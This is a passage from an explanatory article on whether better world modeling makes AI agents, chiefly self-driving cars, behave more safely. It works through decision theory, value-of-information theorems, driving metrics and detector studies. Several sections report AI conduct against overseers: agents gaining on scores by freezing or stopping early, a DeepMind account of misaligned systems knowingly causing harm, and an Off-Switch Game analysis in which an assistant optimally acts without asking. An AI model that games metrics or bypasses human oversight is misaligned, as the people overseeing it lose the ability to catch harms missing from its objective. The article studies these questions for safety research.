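# Does better world modeling make AI agents behave more safely?

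## World models, objectives and what counts as safe behavior

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include a self-driving car and a language model that runs commands on a computer. To choose well, an agent needs some picture of its surroundings and of what each action would lead to, which researchers call a world model. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and test actions in it before they act. World models are improving quickly, but whether that makes agents safer is disputed, because an agent's choices depend on more than its world model.

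### Four sources of a harmful act

Suppose a car nears a crosswalk where a woman stands at the curb beside a parked van. The car keeps its speed, she steps out, and it hits her.

The software's estimate of the current scene may have been wrong, either because it failed to detect the pedestrian or because it mistook her for part of the van. It may have located her correctly but wrongly predicted that she would stay on the curb. It may have got both of these right but treated a small chance of injury as less important than a few seconds of delay, in which case its objective gives harm too little weight. Or the estimate, the prediction and the weights may all have been sound, but the planner, which turns them into an action, ignored or misused them.

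Decision theory has a standard rule for such choices, which is to pick the action with the highest expected utility under current beliefs:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

Here b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the predicted probability that action a leads from s to s′, and U(s′) is the value of s′ according to the objective. "Argmax" means taking the action with the largest total. A false belief is an error in b, a wrong forecast is an error in P, and neglect of harm is an error in U. A planner fails when it does not carry out the maximization, or when it uses numbers other than those given by b, P and U. The world model consists of b and P, and perception is the part that estimates b from sensor data.

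Few real systems compute this sum as written, and a trained network may have no component that corresponds to U. We can still define its objective as whatever its choices in effect maximize. Training usually uses a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as closeness to the path a human driver took. A system can score well on the proxy without doing what the designers want.

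As a made-up example, suppose braking carries a penalty of 1 for the delay and a collision carries a penalty of H. Let b be the probability that the woman is there, and f the probability that, if she is there and the car keeps its speed, she steps out and the car hits her. Braking is the better action when b × f × H is greater than 1. With b = 0.9, f = 0.05 and H = 10,000, the product is 450 and the car brakes. If the car instead estimates b at 0.0001, the product falls to 0.05 and it drives on. It also drives on if it forecasts f as 0.00001 and the other values are unchanged. If H is set to 10, the car drives on even with good estimates of b and f, because the product is 0.45. Perfect perception would raise the product only to 0.5, which is still too low for the car to brake.

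A better world model can even make behavior less safe here. Suppose the car with H = 10 overestimates f at 0.2. The product is 1.8, so it brakes. If a better model corrects the forecast to 0.05, the car no longer brakes, and it hits one in twenty of the people who stand there.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "mistakes" for cases where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, and "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns the line out. False beliefs and wrong forecasts produce mistakes, and a bad objective produces misalignment. A planner that ignores what the system has worked out does not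 fit neatly into either category.

### Kinds of system and kinds of test

How easily investigators can tell these failures apart depends on the agent's design. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, so an investigator can check whether the woman was on the list of detected objects. An end-to-end system is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path or a control command. In both cases, the policy is the whole mapping from what the agent observes to what it does.

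Modular and end-to-end driving systems differ less than their names suggest. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most current end-to-end systems keep internal structure, such as an overhead map of the scene, and that they are end-to-end because training couples all of it to the final plan. End-to-end training was meant to address a weakness of modular systems, whose perception component may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning.

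Building detection and forecasting into the same network as the planner does not guarantee that the planner uses them. UniAD, an end-to-end driving network from 2023, has internal stages for both. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested it on ten routes in the CARLA driving simulator and found that the test software often replaced the network's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. UniAD scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of progress and clean driving with this help, and 20 without it. A dummy car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant speed and steered toward the route point scored 49. The researchers observed that UniAD perceives and predicts well but that its planning stage makes little use of the results, which they suggest may explain its poor driving.

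Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores predictions or plans against recorded data, and the agent's output doesn't affect what comes next. A closed-loop test lets the agent act and scores what follows. In an open-loop replay of the crosswalk, a plan to brake one second late gets a small error because it stays close to the recorded path, but in a closed-loop test the same plan may end in a collision. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence because they cannot measure errors that build on one another or the ability to recover from them.

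### Why an end-to-end agent also has a world model

In a modular self-driving car, the world model is the list of objects and their predicted paths. An end-to-end network may have no such list, but it doesn't necessarily work by reflex. People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it is applied to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that one can view even a plain action policy as implicitly containing one.

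*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; also titled *General agents need world models*) supports that last view. It proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its architecture.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ is fixed. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A general agent is a policy that accepts any goal up to a given depth and satisfies a regret bound, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance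 any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition covers only the agent's performance, not its internal workings.

The proof reads the transition probabilities off the agent's choices between goals. Suppose one wants to know how often hard braking on a wet road ends in a skid. Give the agent an either-or goal: brake hard on a wet road 100 times, and either skid at most r times or skid more than r times. Its first action commits it to one branch. When r is 0, "more than r" is almost certainly the better choice, and when r is 100, "at most r" cannot fail. Somewhere in between a competent agent switches, and an optimal one switches at the median number of skids. If the switch comes at r = 30, the probability of a skid is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the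 whole table of probabilities without a look inside the agent. An agent that falls short of optimal switches less exactly, so the error depends on δ as well as on n:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Increasing the depth a hundredfold makes this bound ten times smaller. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

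The theorem has limits, some of which matter for safety. The same paper proves that agents whose goals extend only to the next step can be optimal without any world model. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good average performance is enough to imply a world model, though the agent need only model what its tasks test.

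The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, and again δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is about 0.005, five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the bound while knowing almost nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand times, and a pedestrian running out from behind a van may well be such an event. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Nobody tests a real driving network on arbitrary goals, so for such a network the result is best read as a strong reason to expect some implicit world model of unknown quality.

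The theorem does not specify which goals the agent has. The goals come from outside, and the full set includes harmful ones. For example, it includes both "everyone reaches the far curb" and "someone does not reach the far curb", so an agent that meets the bound for every goal is competent at both.

### Three measures of safety

Whether a change has made an agent safer depends also on what one counts. The simplest measure is a rate of harm, the number of harmful events per hour, per attempted trip or per kilometer. *TransFuser* (2022), which presents an end-to-end driving system, reports infractions per kilometer, collisions among them. An agent that never moves passes this kind of test, because it causes no collisions in any number of hours or attempted trips. (Per kilometer its rate is zero divided by zero, but a car that rolls forward one meter and parks for good gets a clean zero.)

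Real systems come close to this. Guan and colleagues warn that a driving model which over-optimizes short-term collision avoidance may freeze or crawl. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found the same flaw in a metric that measures comfort rather than harm. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of simulator routes, cut each drive into one-second pieces and checked each piece for jolts and sharp turns, so a car at rest passed every check. Across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still, and the two models with the highest comfort scores had the lowest driving scores. Scoring comfort by distance covered reduced the correlation to 0.06.

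Harm per completed task is total harm divided by the number of tasks finished. Suppose two cars each attempt 100 trips. The first finishes all of them with 5 collisions, and the second finishes 20, gets stuck on the rest and has 2 collisions. The second car looks safer per attempted trip, at 2% against 5%, but twice as dangerous per completed trip, at 10% against 5%. The measure is undefined for a car that never moves, because it completes no trips.

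The third kind of measure combines harm with progress. CARLA's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In *TransFuser*, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A parked car rightly scores zero, but a car that finishes the route and hits one pedestrian gets the same score, 50, as a car that stops halfway without an infraction.

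*PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that multiplying the penalties can also make the score fall as the car drives further at a constant rate of infractions. A car that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route would score 7.2 if it stopped after two tenths and 0.6 if it finished. Agents did gain from stopping early under one version of CARLA's scoring, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), and a later version changed the formula to favor finishing. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a penalty of 1 / (1 + the weighted sum of infractions), with a weight of 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. The same car would then score 8.3 after two tenths and 12.5 at the end, after ten collisions. Driving Score can therefore rise because the car did less harm or because it drove further, and the separate components are needed to tell which.

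### Two opposed answers

One view is that accidents come mostly from misunderstanding the world. Nobody builds a car to hit people, so a car that detects a pedestrian and foresees her next step will brake. Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds agents that plan with world models, called such agents "controllable and safe" in a lecture at Brown University (LeCun (2026), in *World Models*). Zhang and colleagues also see the long-term value of world models in helping machines operate safely. Like other proposals for building safe agents around world models, LeCun's design includes more than prediction. It adds guardrail objectives that constrain the search for actions.

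The opposing view is that a better world model only helps an agent pursue whatever objective it has. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities as a remedy for mistakes, but rely on oversight, training and monitoring to address misalignment. They expect mistakes to be much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that the limits on acceptable behavior often lie outside the world model, so good prediction alone does not justify confidence in what a system will do.

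Data on human drivers partly support each side. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, classified the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% and incapacitated drivers for 10%, so the institute concluded that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they otherwise drove like people. Planning and deciding errors, such as speeding, contributed to about 40%. But the institute did not assume that automated cars would predict better than people, and misjudging a gap in traffic is also a failure of world modeling. A much better world model could therefore probably prevent more than a third of crashes, even if it did not reduce speeding.

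## What value-of-information theory guarantees and what it does not

A theorem supports the view that accidents come mostly from misunderstanding the world. Decision theorists define the value of information as the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for a rational decision-maker, this value is never negative when the information is free. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the idea in the 1920s but never published it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to another from 1931.

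### Good's theorem

Write u(s, a) for the expected utility of action a when the world is in state s, so that the agent's forecasts are already folded in. An agent with beliefs b that chooses at once gets

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

Now let it make an observation first. Result e has probability P(e | s) when the state is s. After each result the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and takes the action that is best given that result. Judged before the observation, its expected utility is

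V(look first) = Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) P(e | s) u(s, a)

For any state, the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1, so we can write the value of choosing at once in the same terms:

V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ b(s) P(e | s) u(s, a)

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum over results and the maximum. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for all results, while an agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, or the same one every time. The sum of the maxima is therefore at least as large as the maximum of the sums. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain from looking first is strictly positive if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the informed agent to a government that can set the best tax regime for each state of the country separately, which raises at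 least as much income overall as a single regime for all of them.

In the crosswalk example, suppose that a pedestrian is present with probability 0.1 and that a car that drives on when one is there always hits them. The agent's loss is 1 for braking and 100 for hitting someone. Without a detector, driving on has an expected loss of 10, so the car always brakes, for a loss of 1. An engineer then adds a detector that gives no false alarms and catches 95% of pedestrians. When it flags nothing, the probability that someone is there falls to about 0.0055 and the expected loss from driving on is only about 0.55, so the car now brakes only when the detector flags someone. Its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.095 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.595, as the theorem guarantees, but its collision rate rises from zero to one in 200 approaches.

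### Comparing two sensors

Good's theorem compares some information with none, whereas engineers more often want to know whether one sensor beats another. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when the answer is the same for everybody. One source of information is a "garbling" of another if somebody who had only the second source's output could reproduce the first by adding random noise to it, without another look at the world. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on sources σ and σ′:

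- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
- Any strategy that a decision-maker could carry out with σ′ is also possible with σ.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, finds σ at least as good as σ′.

A garbling σ′ can't be better than the original σ, because anyone who holds σ can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with σ′. The converse, that σ′ must be a garbling of σ if every decision-maker does at least as well with σ, is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves it with the separating hyperplane theorem. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved it only for two possible states and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a more general treatment that also covers observations with infinitely many possible outcomes.

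By this standard, a detector with a 99% hit rate and no false alarms is better than the one with a 95% hit rate, because discarding about 4% of its flags at random turns it into the other. Many pairs of sensors can't be ranked this way. For example, no amount of added noise turns the 95% detector into one that catches every pedestrian but raises a false alarm on 20% of empty crosswalks, or the reverse. A car that acts on the second detector never hits anyone and has an average loss of 0.28 from braking. With the first, its average loss is 0.095 from braking plus 0.005 times the collision penalty. The first detector is better if that penalty is below 37 and worse if it is above. Which detector gives better information can therefore depend on the objective.

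### What the theorems take for granted

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion of Good's theorem "clearly false", because the proof needs several assumptions that can fail.

The theorem applies only to free information, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean information that requires no money, no time and no missed opportunities. A car moving at 50 km/h covers about 7 meters in the half second that a better estimate of the scene might take, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the estimate is worth that delay.

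The guarantee also assumes that gathering information doesn't change what is being observed. Skyrms's example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Other people's reactions can also violate this assumption. If pedestrians learn that a car with a good detector brakes reliably and start stepping out in front of it, the detector has changed the probability it was meant to measure.

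The guarantee holds only if the agent makes full use of the evidence and knows beforehand that it will. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly on every observation and then picks the worst action available. The driving network UniAD seems to be a milder real case, because its planning stage makes little use of the output of its perception stages.

Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. She can make out its position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so her evidence favors "even" although the truth is odd. Whenever the truth is even, her evidence favors "odd". She is then offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she buys neither. If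 she looks first, she always buys the losing one. This happens because she can't tell exactly which evidence she received. If she knew it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether perception works this way. Ahmed and Salow claim only that the matter isn't obvious, which is enough to show that Good's theorem isn't a platitude.

The agent's prior beliefs must also be right for the gain to be real and not just expected by the agent. Suppose the car still estimates a 0.1 probability that a pedestrian is present when it drives on a street beside a school, where the true probability is 0.5. Without a detector, it brakes every time, for a loss of 1. With the 95% detector, it drives on whenever nothing is flagged and hits someone in 2.5% of approaches. Its true average loss, by its own weights, is then 0.475 from braking plus 2.5 from collisions,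 or 2.975, almost three times the loss without the detector.

The remaining assumption matters most for safety. Both theorems count utility by the agent's own objective.

### Accuracy and harm at the crosswalk

Suppose the true loss from a collision is 1,000, not the 100 in the car's objective. Always braking gives both the designer and the car a loss of 1. With the 95% detector, the designer's expected loss is 0.095 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.095. The detector is free and never raises a false alarm, and it cuts the car's expected loss by about 40%, but it multiplies the designer's by about five.

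We can follow this across the whole range of accuracy. If the detector catches a fraction h of pedestrians and flags nothing, the probability that someone is there is

0.1(1 − h) / (1 − 0.1h)

The car drives on when 100 times this probability is below 1, which requires h to be above 10/11, or about 0.909. Below that hit rate, the car brakes at every crosswalk, even when the detector reports nothing, and hits nobody. Just above it, the collision probability, 0.1(1 − h), jumps from zero to about 0.9%. It then falls linearly, returning to zero when the detector is perfect.

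| Hit rate | What the car does when nothing is flagged | Collisions per approach | Agent's expected cost | Designer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no detector) | brakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | brakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.91 | drives on | 0.9% | 0.991 | 9.091 |
| 0.95 | drives on | 0.5% | 0.595 | 5.095 |
| 0.99 | drives on | 0.1% | 0.199 | 1.099 |
| 1.00 | drives on | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each detector in the table is at least as good as the one above it in Blackwell's sense, and the agent's cost never rises. But harm and the designer's cost both do, and the designer's cost returns to its starting level only at a hit rate of about 0.991. An engineer who tested only detectors with hit rates between 0.91 and 1 would see collisions fall with every improvement and might conclude that better perception always makes this car safer.

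Correcting the objective doesn't remove the jump in collision probability. A car that weighs a collision at 1,000 keeps braking until the hit rate passes 0.991, and then its collision probability goes from zero to about 0.09%. The designer would accept this trade, though, because by the designer's own weights the time saved is worth more than the harm added.

The effect also depends on how the car behaved before. With a collision weight of only 5 and no detector, the car drives on every time, because the expected loss from doing so is only 0.5, and it hits someone in 10% of approaches. Any detector of this kind then makes it safer, and at a hit rate of 0.95 it has the same 0.5% collision rate as the car with a weight of 100. Better perception makes a reckless agent safer from the start, but it can make a cautious agent more dangerous if the agent was cautious because it lacked information.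 Few real cars brake at every crosswalk, so the reckless case is probably closer to an ordinary upgrade in perception. The other case does occur, though, and researchers have trained simulated agents whose true reward fell when their sensing improved.

### Risk compensation in human drivers

People make similar trades. Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel better protected to offset some of that protection by taking more risks, for instance by driving faster or paying less attention. The best-known test concerns anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. These brakes resemble the detector, though they provide no information, because they lower the risk of driving in a given way and so change how a person with fixed priorities will choose to drive.

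*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment that randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing a strong form of the idea, risk homeostasis theory, according to which drivers keep their risk at a level they accept and cancel out any safety measure that doesn't change that level. The drivers with anti-lock brakes had, if anything, more accidents than the others. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe the car was under certain conditions. Only some of this matches the crosswalk car, which makes a deliberate trade based on accurate beliefs, while a driver who overestimates the brakes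 has a false belief.

Later evidence from ordinary drivers also suggests compensation but is harder to interpret. According to Purdue News, Mannering and fellow researchers followed the same drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992 and concluded that changes in driving cancelled the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* examined a year of national data from Israel and found more speeding tickets where cars had the safety systems it studied. When the analysis used parking tickets as a sign of a general readiness to break rules, the link held only for drivers with parking tickets. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that compensation varies a great deal between people.

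Critics have attacked both the concept of risk compensation and the evidence for it. The British transport research organization TRL found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suspected that something in the design kept many people from getting the benefit, even when they understood the system. Younger men may be physically better able to work the brakes. On that account, the drivers didn't trade safety for anything. A car that stops sooner also leaves less room for the car behind it, which can add crashes even if its own driver behaves no differently. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept from HIV prevention, traces it to a 1975 analysis by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American car safety standards had no overall effect. The critique reports that later work proved those results wrong.

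So human drivers seem to offset some of the safety they gain, and occasionally all of it, by taking more risks, but the offset need not be complete. A planner that maximizes expected utility is more predictable in this respect, because when its estimate of the risk falls, the weights in its utility function determine how much safety it trades for its other goals.

### When the agent and its principal want different things

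In the crosswalk example, the car's objective differed from the designer's only in how heavily it penalized a collision. Economists study the more general problem of a principal who relies on an agent with its own aims, in which information can harm the principal more directly.

Suppose a contractor is wiring a house. Careful work is worth 2 each to the owner and the contractor. Shoddy work is worth nothing to the owner, and it is worth 5 to the contractor if no inspector comes and −3 if one does. An inspector comes half the time. If the contractor doesn't know whether one will come, he expects only 1 on average from shoddy work, so he works carefully and both get 2. If he finds out in advance, he does shoddy work whenever no inspector is coming. His average payoff rises from 2 to 3.5, and the owner's falls from 2 to 1.

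*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a similar example in which the principal controls what the agent learns. With no information, the agent picks the option that suits the principal, who gets a payoff of about 0.71, but with full information the agent's choice leaves the principal with 0. The principal therefore does best by telling the agent nothing.

A principal can avoid such losses by keeping the right to decide. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a better-informed agent never hurts a principal who remains free to take her own action. If she delegates the decision, she must weigh the agent's extra knowledge against the difference between their preferences. The paper measures that difference with a "disagreement interval" and shows that a wider interval can only lower what the principal gets from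 delegating.

The crosswalk example has such an interval. The car drives on when it puts the probability of a pedestrian below 0.01, but the designer would want it to do so only below 0.001, so they disagree between those values. Without the detector, the probability is 0.1 and both favor braking. If a 95% detector stays silent, the probability falls to about 0.0055, and the car drives on when the designer would want it to brake. If a 99.5% detector stays silent, it falls to about 0.0006, and both favor driving on. The weaker detector does harm because it moves the car's belief into the range where the car's objective is wrong, while the stronger one moves the belief past that range. No designer can take back the decision in the second before a collision, so keeping the right to decide gives no protection here.

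A principal who keeps the decision but has to rely on the agent's reports is still not completely protected. Green, in *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer*, models an agent who makes an observation and reports it to a decision-maker with different utilities. The agent may report it inaccurately, and better information may be harmful, although Green also gives a condition under which it helps. Green and Stokey (2007), in *A two-person game of information transmission*, study the same problem for two players who may differ in both their prior beliefs and how they value outcomes.

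### An assistant with an off switch

Information can have awkward effects even when the two sides want the same thing. In the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model, a human and an AI assistant share one payoff. The assistant can take an action, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide whether the action goes ahead. Only the human knows whether the action is good, so the assistant does best to wait. Waiting is deference because it leaves the human free to switch the assistant off.

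That result depends on the human knowing everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It lets each player see only part of the state and looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected shared payoff. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, running modern code has a payoff of −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0, and running nothing has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant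 runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. In this example, the human is perfectly rational and has the same goals as the assistant, yet she is better off when it sometimes bypasses the off switch.

The case is simple when one player's observations are redundant, meaning that they depend on the state of the world only through what the other player observes, and so tell the other player nothing new about it. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations are redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait, and if the human's are redundant, some optimal pair has it never wait. In both cases the player who knows more can make the decision alone, even if neither player sees the whole state.

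In the cases in between, the assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more. In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the human can see only the first digit. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for the human to approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1, and no run ever does damage. If the human can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, so that when it does ask, the human can infer that the code is of the other type. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but in one case out of six the assistant runs code that does damage worth 2. As in the crosswalk example, better information raises expected utility but introduces harm where there was none.

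Communication can have the same effect. The table below adapts one case of an example from Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised from 2 to 3 to break a tie between two policies. The assistant sees the column and the human sees the row. The four rows are equally likely, and the payoff is 0 if the action doesn't go ahead.

| Human sees | Assistant sees A1 (probability 0.25) | Assistant sees A2 (probability 0.25) | Assistant sees A3 (probability 0.5) |
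|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| B3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| B4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is always to wait, and the human approves only in row B4. The average payoff is 7.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages before it acts, it still can't report all three observations. It does best by using the messages to tell A1 from A2, where a wrong approval lowers the payoff by 40. In A3 a mistake lowers it by only 2, so the assistant acts without asking. It now waits for the human in half of all cases, and the average payoff rises to 9.875, compared with at most 9.75 if it still always waited. With a third message, the assistant can report everything it sees and always wait, which raises the average payoff to 10.375. Garber and colleagues show that a channel too limited to report everything can make deference arbitrarily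 rare.

The shared payoff does not fall in any of these changes. Garber and colleagues prove that it never can under optimal play, whether the players get better observations or more messages, which extends Good's and Blackwell's results to two players with one objective. The guarantee requires a sophisticated human. If she ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals about its observation, giving her better information can lower the shared payoff. The model also covers only a single round of play in which asking carries no penalty, and nobody knows how often cases like these arise in practice.

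If the payoff includes everything the human cares about, she has no reason to object to an assistant that asks less often. But Garber and colleagues warn that a formal payoff can leave out some of what people want. In that case, an assistant that no longer asks also removes her chance to stop an action whose harm is missing from the payoff.

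## Better detection and better forecasting in driving systems

Modular driving systems are useful for testing whether better world modeling makes an agent safer, because engineers can replace the object detector and leave everything else alone. The detector gives the planner a list of nearby road users with their positions, sizes and headings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for deciding when this list is accurate enough for safe driving. Developers ranked detectors by their accuracy on recorded data, with little evidence of how well those rankings predicted crashes.

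### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) supplied the first such evidence in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight kinds of detector that work from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors of varying quality. They then tested each detector in the same simulated car, keeping the rest of the driving system unchanged. A tracker linked detections from one moment to the next and estimated speeds. A neural network called PlanT then chose a path, and a simple controller turned that path into steering and throttle.

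Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The researchers counted collisions, computed the Driving Score, and measured detection accuracy from logs of the same drives. They averaged the results over the routes, so each correlation is based on 16 points, one per detector.

The researchers compared several measures of detection. Average precision rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones, and a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box closely overlaps the true box. The nuScenes Detection Score, named after a driving dataset, requires only that the centers of the two boxes be close together. Half of the score depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, heading and speed of the objects it finds. The displacement measures are planner-centric, meaning that they measure a detector's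 effect on the plan, by comparing the path the planner chooses from the detected objects with the path it would choose from the true ones.

| Measure of detection | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.770 | 0.784 |
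| Displacement at the end of the plan | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The table omits the signs of the correlations, but better detection went with fewer collisions and a higher Driving Score. A correlation of 0.907 means a straight line fitted to the points would account for about 82% of the variance in collisions. Because only the detector differed, the detectors must have caused any differences in collisions that were not due to chance.

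The ranking of the measures is less certain. With 16 points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.907 runs from about 0.75 to 0.97, and the one around 0.770 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92. The points also come in pairs that share an architecture, so they are not fully independent.

Schreier and colleagues also tried weighting each object by the inverse of its distance from the car. This raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.903 to 0.955, probably because many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly in front. But it lowered the correlation with Driving Score. The researchers explain that the weighting favors cars that drive defensively, and these complete less of their routes, which Driving Score penalizes. Some of the 0.955 may also reflect shorter drives, because collisions are counted as a total and a car that gets stuck halfway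 has fewer chances to hit anything.

Two features of the setup limit how far the result generalizes. Every detector fed the same planner, and another planner might depend on different details of the object list. The simulator also supplied the true lane position and the true state of every traffic light, so the car could not misread either. The car's remaining task was mostly to avoid other road users, which the planner already did well, so missed objects were an obvious cause of crashes. The study shows that detection matters a great deal when the planner is good, but it can't show how much detection would help a car with a bad planner or a bad objective.

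The closest thing to a later replication found similar results. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that in their own earlier closed-loop simulations, collision rate had a correlation of 0.699 with average precision and 0.806 with the nuScenes Detection Score, both lower than in the 2023 study. Combining the nuScenes score with their own safety measure raised the correlation to 0.925. That measure checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it places the near side of the object no farther away than it is. A box one meter too close therefore scores better than a box one meter too far, although both are equally inaccurate.

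Liao and colleagues then used a similar idea to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end network with an internal detection stage. They added a training term that puts more weight on the parts of an object nearest the car. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate of the network's plans fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a drop of almost 30%. Its nuScenes Detection Score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. The tests were open-loop, meaning they checked planned paths against recorded traffic, but the results suggest that a detector can become safer while its general accuracy gets a little worse.

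It is debatable whether this counts as better world modeling. In examples from another detector, Liao and colleagues found that the new training moved predicted boxes toward the car. If a planner keeps a fixed distance from every box, it will stay farther from an object whose predicted box is too close to the car. Similarly, the overestimated forecast in the crosswalk example made a car brake despite its weak objective. A cautious bias in perception can therefore partly substitute for a heavier collision penalty.

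### Judging a detector by its effect on the plan

The weak showing of the planner-centric measures was a surprise, because the argument for them is a good one. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, pointed out that average precision gives roughly the same penalty for a phantom car directly ahead as for one 30 meters behind. Only the first is likely to cause a dangerous maneuver. Instead of writing rules for which errors matter, they trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive given the objects around it, and used this planner to score detectors:

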